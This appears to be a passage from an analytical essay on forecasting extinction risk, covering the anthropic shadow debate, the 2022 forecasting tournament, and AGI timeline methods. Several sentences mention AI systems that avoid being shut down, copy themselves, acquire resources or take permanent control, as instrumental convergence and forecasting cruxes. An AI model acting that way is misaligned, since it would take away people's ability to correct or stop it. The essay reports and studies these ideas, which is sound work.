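The limits fail if the step cannot happen early. If it always takes exactly 195,000 years, everyone who looks back will find at least that many safe years, and only the last 5,000 count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million). Anyone who explains the human record by such luck has to believe that an early start to science was even less likely. Yet people in parts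 of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that no correction is necessary. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* had suggested the same more tentatively in 2022. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and shows one eruption, which humans survived. As before, humans have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A scientist wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

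| Evidence | Chance it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survived all 11 periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| Only one eruption happened, given that humans survived | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors should expect to find few eruptions even in a dangerous world, which is why the single eruption favours 1/2 once survival is taken for granted. But survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. The scientist would get the same combined result, 72 to 1, if eruptions were harmless, because the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption applies under both hypotheses and cancels out.

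Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a similar mistake when they corrected their limits. They took for granted that humans had survived long enough to develop science, although that survival is also evidence of a low risk. Including this evidence restores the original limits.

Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies the earth and would exist whether or not humans had died out. She can clearly treat humanity's 200,000 years of survival as evidence that the risk of extinction is low. A human scientist with the same records differs from her only in knowing that he is the human and she is the Martian, and it is hard to see how that could change the risk from volcanoes.

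Thomas accepts that one step in his argument is controversial. Some philosophers think a person should first consider what she would believe if she did not know who she was. Suppose she gives equal chances to a world of 10 people and a world of 100. Her chance of being a particular person is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning who she is favours the small world. Since an extinction reduces the number of people who ever live, this reasoning can change the probability she gives to it. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on this. Otherwise, if a coin toss might affect how many people will ever exist, a person would need a theory about that number before she could say how likely the coin is to land heads.

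This dispute matters little for the limits on natural extinction. Even if Thomas is wrong, the limits weaken by less than a factor of two unless science could not have appeared early, and the extinction rates of other mammals do not depend on human survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided the problem for disasters that destroy whole planets. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. According to Thomas, their method puts the typical time between such disasters at 2.5 billion years or more, with 95% confidence.

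### Hazards that did not exist before

The survival record sets an upper limit only on risks that were present throughout it and have not grown since. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the 200,000 years. A yearly extinction risk would have to be as high as 1 in 35 to reduce the chance of surviving 81 years to 10%. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year since 1945, humans would still have had a 92% chance of reaching 2026. Their survival is therefore almost no evidence against a risk of that size, and no evidence about weapons not yet invented.

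A long safe past can be reassuring about a new technology if nature has already done the same thing many times. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider might set off a process that destroys the earth. They noted that cosmic rays strike the earth and the moon with far more energy than any collider could reach, and that both have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed a history in which the earth was destroyed. If Thomas is right, this long survival is good evidence that colliders are safe, provided that the natural collisions are similar enough to those in a collider. There is no comparable natural record for nuclear war.

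The limits also give partial information about natural hazards that modern life has made worse. A disease that once would have died out in one valley can now spread by air travel. If natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits imply that modern conditions have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold using the limit of 1 in 870,000. Anyone who claims the risk is that high should be able to explain what caused such an increase.

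Treating the lack of a record as a sign of danger is equally wrong. Laplace's rule gives a technology in its first year a 50% chance of causing human extinction that year and a 99% chance of doing so within 74 years. If that were right for every invention, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the first year of just 20 of them. Humans have survived many more, so new technologies are not highly dangerous on average. But most of them were things like bicycles and refrigerators, so their record is a poor guide to the risk from engineered viruses.

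Giving an unprecedented event a 50% chance because nothing is known about it leads to contradictions. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a guest post on the economics site Econlib, suggests asking people who do this for several probabilities at once. If ignorance justified 50% for a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, it would also justify 50% for the next 50 years, and 50% for the following 50 if the first 50 were peaceful. Together, the two 50-year figures imply a 75% chance over the century, not 50%.

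Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that the evidence for this is much more speculative. They cite President Kennedy's view that the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and if it were 1 in 100,000, Kennedy's lower estimate would imply a risk of 1 in 300,000, below the limit of 1 in 87,000.

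A forecaster choosing between such figures has to study how a nuclear war could kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to reach people in a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Unlike a count of the years since 1945, climate models and data on food stocks can help to estimate whether a war would do that.

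## Existential risk by 2100: the tournament of 2022

Forecasts of risks that people have only recently created depend mostly on judgement. The largest attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The organisers, who included Tetlock and FRI's research director, Karger, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, disease and climate, and offered prizes to participants who persuaded others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reverses the two numbers, but her table counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

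Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later, the two groups discussed them in mixed teams. Before their final update, participants read another team's arguments.

FRI could pay for accuracy only on questions that would resolve soon. For forecasts about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Participants gave their own probabilities separately, so they could state an unusual opinion without losing money, but their payment also did not depend on whether that opinion was right.

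### What the two groups forecast

An AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. AI extinction meant that AI kills everyone or reduces the population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
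| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', mostly because the experts thought an AI catastrophe was more likely. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that superforecasters thought 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction and experts thought 25%. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figure is only about 2%, perhaps because nobody would be trying to kill the remaining survivors.

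The groups also differed about timing. Superforecasters placed more than 90% of the extinction risk from AI after 2050, compared with about 63% for the experts.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

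All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15% over the following year, according to Scott Alexander's essay *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, and most kept their forecasts.

### Toby Ord's estimates

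The best-known earlier estimates are from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. In the table below, the superforecasters' figures are for extinction by 2100, while Ord's are for any permanent loss of humanity's prospects by about 2120.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
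| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | 16.7% |

Ord presents his numbers as his best judgement after reviewing the evidence, not as the result of a calculation. He writes that they should be about the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%, still well above the superforecasters' estimate.

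His broader definition could explain part of the difference over AI, since an AI system might take permanent control without killing everyone. It is unlikely to explain why his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times as high. The superforecasters had less opportunity to debate that risk. FRI's funders worried that discussion might spread dangerous information, so FRI asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament.

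Ord's figure for the risk from AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. Hadshar is therefore not quite right in writing that they agree about the relative size of the risks, with AI about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war and nuclear war about ten times as dangerous as natural hazards.

The superforecasters' figure for natural hazards is close to the 0.004% that Laplace's rule gives from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*. Their other figures can't be checked this way. Their probabilities for the five causes in the table add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from all causes. Medians of separate questions need not add up to the median for the total, and participants may have allowed for causes that nobody asked about, but the gap is a reason not to rely much on the second digit of any of these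 numbers.

### Months of argument changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. This would be puzzling, they write, if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal Bayesians. They suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they could not soon be proved wrong.

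They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. A more innocent explanation is that these people think AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people, so they worry about 2100 and not about 2024. The same people overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run. That is harder to explain by reasoning alone, though it could happen if they mostly talked to people who agreed with them.

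Some participants blame the format. One recalls, in comments under FRI's announcement, that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he also says he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

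The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A broader group of AI experts might have given lower figures. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, one of the main arguments for thinking AI dangerous, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

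### What the disagreement was about

To find out whether better discussion would help, FRI ran an *adversarial collaboration* in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed about the risk from AI worked together to work out why. The organisers chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. FRI published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

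Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world economic output below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

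The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that poor engagement was not the main problem. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates for 2100. In the organisers' example of a fairly good crux, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. She will lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't.

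One of the best cruxes participants found was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The average is small even though one result would change the skeptics' estimate a lot. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger explains that the skeptics gave the METR finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

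The groups also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

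The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The organisers take this as evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing. They are probably right, but this question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the groups would agree on extinction alone over a thousand years.

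More general views of the world also contributed to the disagreement. Skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the skeptics wanted demonstrations. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI had also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so some of the disagreement is probably about how fragile civilisation is.

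### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Among tournament participants, the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

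Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that nothing would change and another that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than the rule that trends would continue.

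Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. This table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
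| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For each of the four outcomes, the ratio between the columns favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes are far from independent, since language models improved quickly at almost everything.

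Experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expected faster progress in their own field. The same tendency made their forecasts of climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

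### A track record is not a licence

Giving more weight to participants who were right about 2024 would hardly change the tournament's estimates of risk by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view about extinction.

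Short-range skill may still help at long range. With 169 people, an estimated correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, and luck in a set of 38 questions would make any real relationship look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. A modest link could therefore exist undetected. But a superforecaster who cites her record as a reason to accept 0.38%, or an expert who cites the MATH result as a reason to accept 3%, is assuming a link that the data do not show.

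Superforecasters' errors on AI might still seem a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, and their answers to a survey after the tournament help to show by how much. The superforecasters who took the survey gave a median estimate of 0.225% for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. When FRI asked them to assume that AGI, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly, would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so the superforecasters' figure was still only a sixth of the experts' under that assumption.

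People who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew from earlier tournaments. They were no better than experts at predicting experts. Since accuracy on real outcomes was not linked to lower estimates, high reciprocal scores are a poor reason to prefer those estimates.

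### When the wording moves the answer

Alongside the tournament, FRI asked members of the public to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Percentages may encourage people to choose a number between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. Either way, most respondents probably had no definite probability in mind before FRI asked.

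An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but a critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter. It would still change estimates by a factor of 750, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups. The tournament's background material could also have influenced participants, because it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%.

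The wording of a question also affects AI researchers' answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other researchers, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome happening *because humans could not control advanced AI*. Their median was 10%, although an outcome with a particular cause cannot be more likely than the outcome from any cause.

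An outcome can correct a bad estimate of an everyday risk, but it will hardly ever help to choose between 1% and 0.01%. Suppose one person gives each of these probabilities to a catastrophe by 2100, and it does not happen. The evidence then favours the lower estimate by 0.9999/0.99, or 1.01 to 1. To favour it by 10 to 1, the world would need *n* such periods without a catastrophe, where

(0.9999/0.99)ⁿ = 10

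This gives *n* ≈ 231, or about 17,000 years if each period lasts 74 years and the risk never changes. A single catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 100 to 1, but no one could use that evidence if the catastrophe were human extinction.

Researchers could instead test forecasters on many different unlikely events. If a forecaster gives 0.01% to each of 500 independent events that really have a 1% chance, about five will happen, and the chance that none does is below 1%, so the test would quickly reveal the error. It would show whether forecasters can handle small probabilities in general, but they could pass it by looking up base rates, which do not exist for extinction.

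### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are three ways to support a probability, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. A forecaster can count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no set of past cases is comparable to extinction by AI. She can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. Otherwise she has only her own judgement, and nobody can check whether she is good at judging events this rare. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a probability whose basis nobody can check is not such a reason.

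Their description of the evidence is hard to dispute after the tournament. But the reply that Tetlock, Lu and Mellers gave Taleb applies here too: a choice of precautions already rests on an unstated probability. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. It is worth its cost if the risk is higher than

cost ÷ (0.1 × loss)

If we count only the 8.3 billion people now alive and value each life, somewhat arbitrarily, at $1 million, the loss from human extinction is $8.3 quadrillion. A $10 billion precaution that would eliminate the risk is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.00012%. A government that rejects it is acting as though the risk were lower or the precaution would not work.

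This reply shows that some judgement is unavoidable, but not that a survey median is a good judgement. The government in the example also has to guess how much of the risk the precaution removes, and its guess of a tenth may be even less reliable than the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic and still object to giving an invented number the same authority as a measured one.

Deciding whether to take a precaution often doesn't require a single estimate of the risk. A $10 billion precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.0012%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both far above that, so the two groups should agree to take it. If the precaution cost $10 trillion, it would be worthwhile only above 1.2%, and they should disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk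 were negligible. Their dispute with people who want to use the probabilities is therefore about expensive measures, such as strict limits on who may develop AI.

The tournament's participants also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. In surveys before and after it, FRI asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. In the later survey, superforecasters put nuclear war first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". The survey answers don't show how much a government should spend in total, because FRI fixed each budget.

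*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends stating a range instead of a single probability. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which the paper calls *belief*, and at most 4/6, which it calls *plausibility*. The gap between them shows how much is unknown, which a single figure in the middle would hide.

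Anyone can count the sides of a die, but with AI someone has to decide whose estimates define the range, and that decision can matter more than anything the forecasters disagree about. In the example above, removing a tenth of the risk is worth about $3 trillion if the lower end is the superforecasters' 0.38%, but about $55 million if it is the 1 in 15 million that the public gave when answering in odds.

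## When artificial general intelligence will arrive

The risk from AI this century depends partly on when AGI arrives. In FRI's survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose more than fourfold when they had to assume AGI by 2070. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the methods for forecasting that date. They had language models draft most of the text, which they then checked. They found that estimates from several different methods had moved earlier, but that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to test those methods against.

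Forecasters disagree about what would count as AGI. It has no precedent and can arrive only once, so they cannot build up a record of forecasting it or take a base rate from earlier cases. Demographers forecasting world population in 2100, by contrast, agree on what counts as a person and can check some of the UN's older projections against the actual population in years that have now passed.

### What counts as AGI

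Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. One, from OpenAI's charter, covers systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. A stricter definition requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at almost every cognitive task. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities.

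They also distinguish between the first system with a given ability, the widespread use of such systems, and measurable effects on the economy. American factories became much more productive only two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

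AI researchers who are given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it already exists. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, the news site Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible.

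### Old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match people, the earliest from 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected this 15 to 25 years after making their prediction. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

Forecasts that keep putting AGI 20 years away can be reasonable. If the chance of AGI is 3.4% every year, the chance of getting through 20 years without it is 0.966²⁰, or 50%, so the median date stays 20 years away until AGI arrives. But someone who assumed this rate in 1956, when Dartmouth College hosted the first workshop on AI, would have given only a 9% chance of reaching 2026 without AGI. The long wait is fairly good evidence that the early forecasters were too optimistic. It is weaker evidence about the chance of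 AGI next year, because far more people and computers are now working on AGI.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suggest that most early forecasts failed because there was no way to measure progress towards their target. They contrast these with a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a plot of the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Russell and Norvig could see how far the programs still had to go because chess ratings put programs and people on the same scale, but there is no such scale for general intelligence.

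### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, with nearly identical questions. Some respondents give the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others give the chance that it will happen within each of three fixed periods. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

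| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In both questions, machines must do the work better and more cheaply than people, without help. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can also do every occupation. The dates for occupations, on the right, should therefore be no later than the dates for tasks, in the middle. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 survey the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks.

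Sarma and colleagues think the later date also allows for the time businesses need to adopt the technology, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The order of the questions may matter more. Before they considered all occupations, respondents gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. That probably made them think of obstacles that the word "task" does not bring to mind. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers still do not know why the gap is so large.

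The result also depends on whether respondents are asked for a year at a given probability or a probability at a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. This suggests that most respondents had no settled view beforehand, as with the public's estimates of extinction risk.

The results of the December 2024 survey appeared in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who published at six leading venues in 2023, and used the answers of 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. This may make the survey's forecast date later than it would otherwise be. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*,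 Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth in AI's abilities than people at the leading companies were.

The forecast date for AGI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and has become earlier in each survey since. The largest drop, between 2022 and 2023, coincided with the release of ChatGPT, but the 2023 survey also recruited from six venues instead of two, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2024 survey used the same six venues, so the change of venues can't explain that year's further drop of five years. The more serious objection to all four surveys is that building AI systems is a different skill from forecasting them, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI.

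### Starting from a base rate

Tom Davidson (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, took almost the opposite approach in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew how long people had been trying to build it and roughly how often comparable projects succeed, but who knew nothing about the state of AI.

He started from Laplace's rule, but replaced its 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower figure. To choose one, he considered reference classes such as ambitious goals in science and engineering, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. With 70 years of failure since 1956, the adjusted rule gives:

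| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 6% |

This calculation counts 1960 and 2025 as one attempt each, although 2025 had far more researchers and computing power. Davidson therefore also counted attempts by growth in research and in computation, not just by year. This raised his central estimates of the chance of AGI, made in 2021, to 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

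The formula ignores what people know about the state of AI, so it would give the same answer whether the best programs could barely play chess or could already do half of all office work. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point, and they are useful for that. Someone who starts at 8% for 2036 and ends at 50% has multiplied the odds by 11.5, so she should be able to point to evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

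### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Since no one knows how much that is, she used comparisons with biology, called *biological anchors*. The lowest anchor assumes that training would take as many operations as a human brain performs while a person grows up. That is about 10²⁴, since a brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person reaches the age of 30 after about 10⁹ seconds. The highest anchor counts all the operations that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Several anchors in between assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in how much training it would need.

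Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reduced the requirement over time as algorithms improved. She then used chip prices and company spending to forecast how much computation the best-funded project could buy each year. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the total weight of the requirements that such a project could meet by then.

The median was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, because algorithms and spending had both advanced faster than she assumed. Sarma and colleagues cite a later analysis that applied newer data to models of this kind and estimated a date around 2030.

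They object that estimates of the brain's computation vary by several powers of ten, and that nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI. The first problem matters less the faster computation grows. The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 15 to 20 months. At that rate, an estimate 10,000 times too low makes the forecast date only five to seven years too early. But much of the growth has come from higher spending, which cannot multiply indefinitely. If computation later doubled only every two and a half years, the same error would make the date 33 years too early.

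Some of the anchors can already be tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the lowest anchor requires, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy. The higher anchors cannot be tested yet because they require more operations than is currently feasible.

In a 2023 model, Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Under a wide range of assumptions, the time between AI that helps researchers slightly and AI that can replace them shrinks to a few years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the result depends mostly on how fast AI takes over research tasks, which is just as uncertain. They add that no independent group has systematically replicated either model.

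### Extending a trend in task length

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

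A person works about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 2,000 is

log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

| Doubling time | Days to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 620 | late 2027 |
| 207 days (nearly seven months) | 1,440 | early 2030 |

This calculation assumes that the trend will hold. If the first doubling takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait falls from 1,440 days to about 1,080. If each takes 10% longer, the wait rises to about 1,950 days. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and extrapolating a trend cannot predict when that would happen.

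It also assumes that METR's tasks represent real work well. Most of them are self-contained and have a clear goal that a computer can check, while a year-long project involves colleagues, changing aims and mistakes that surface months later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

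A success rate of 50% may not be enough either. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long. Making up that difference takes another 2.3 doublings, or about 210 days at the faster rate and 480 at the slower one.

Finally, the starting value may be wrong. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set contains too few tasks of that length. If the true horizon was 8 or 32 hours, the date moves by one doubling time, or 89 to 207 days, so an error in the starting value matters less than an error in the doubling time. More importantly, METR cannot tell whether the trend is continuing until it has longer tasks.

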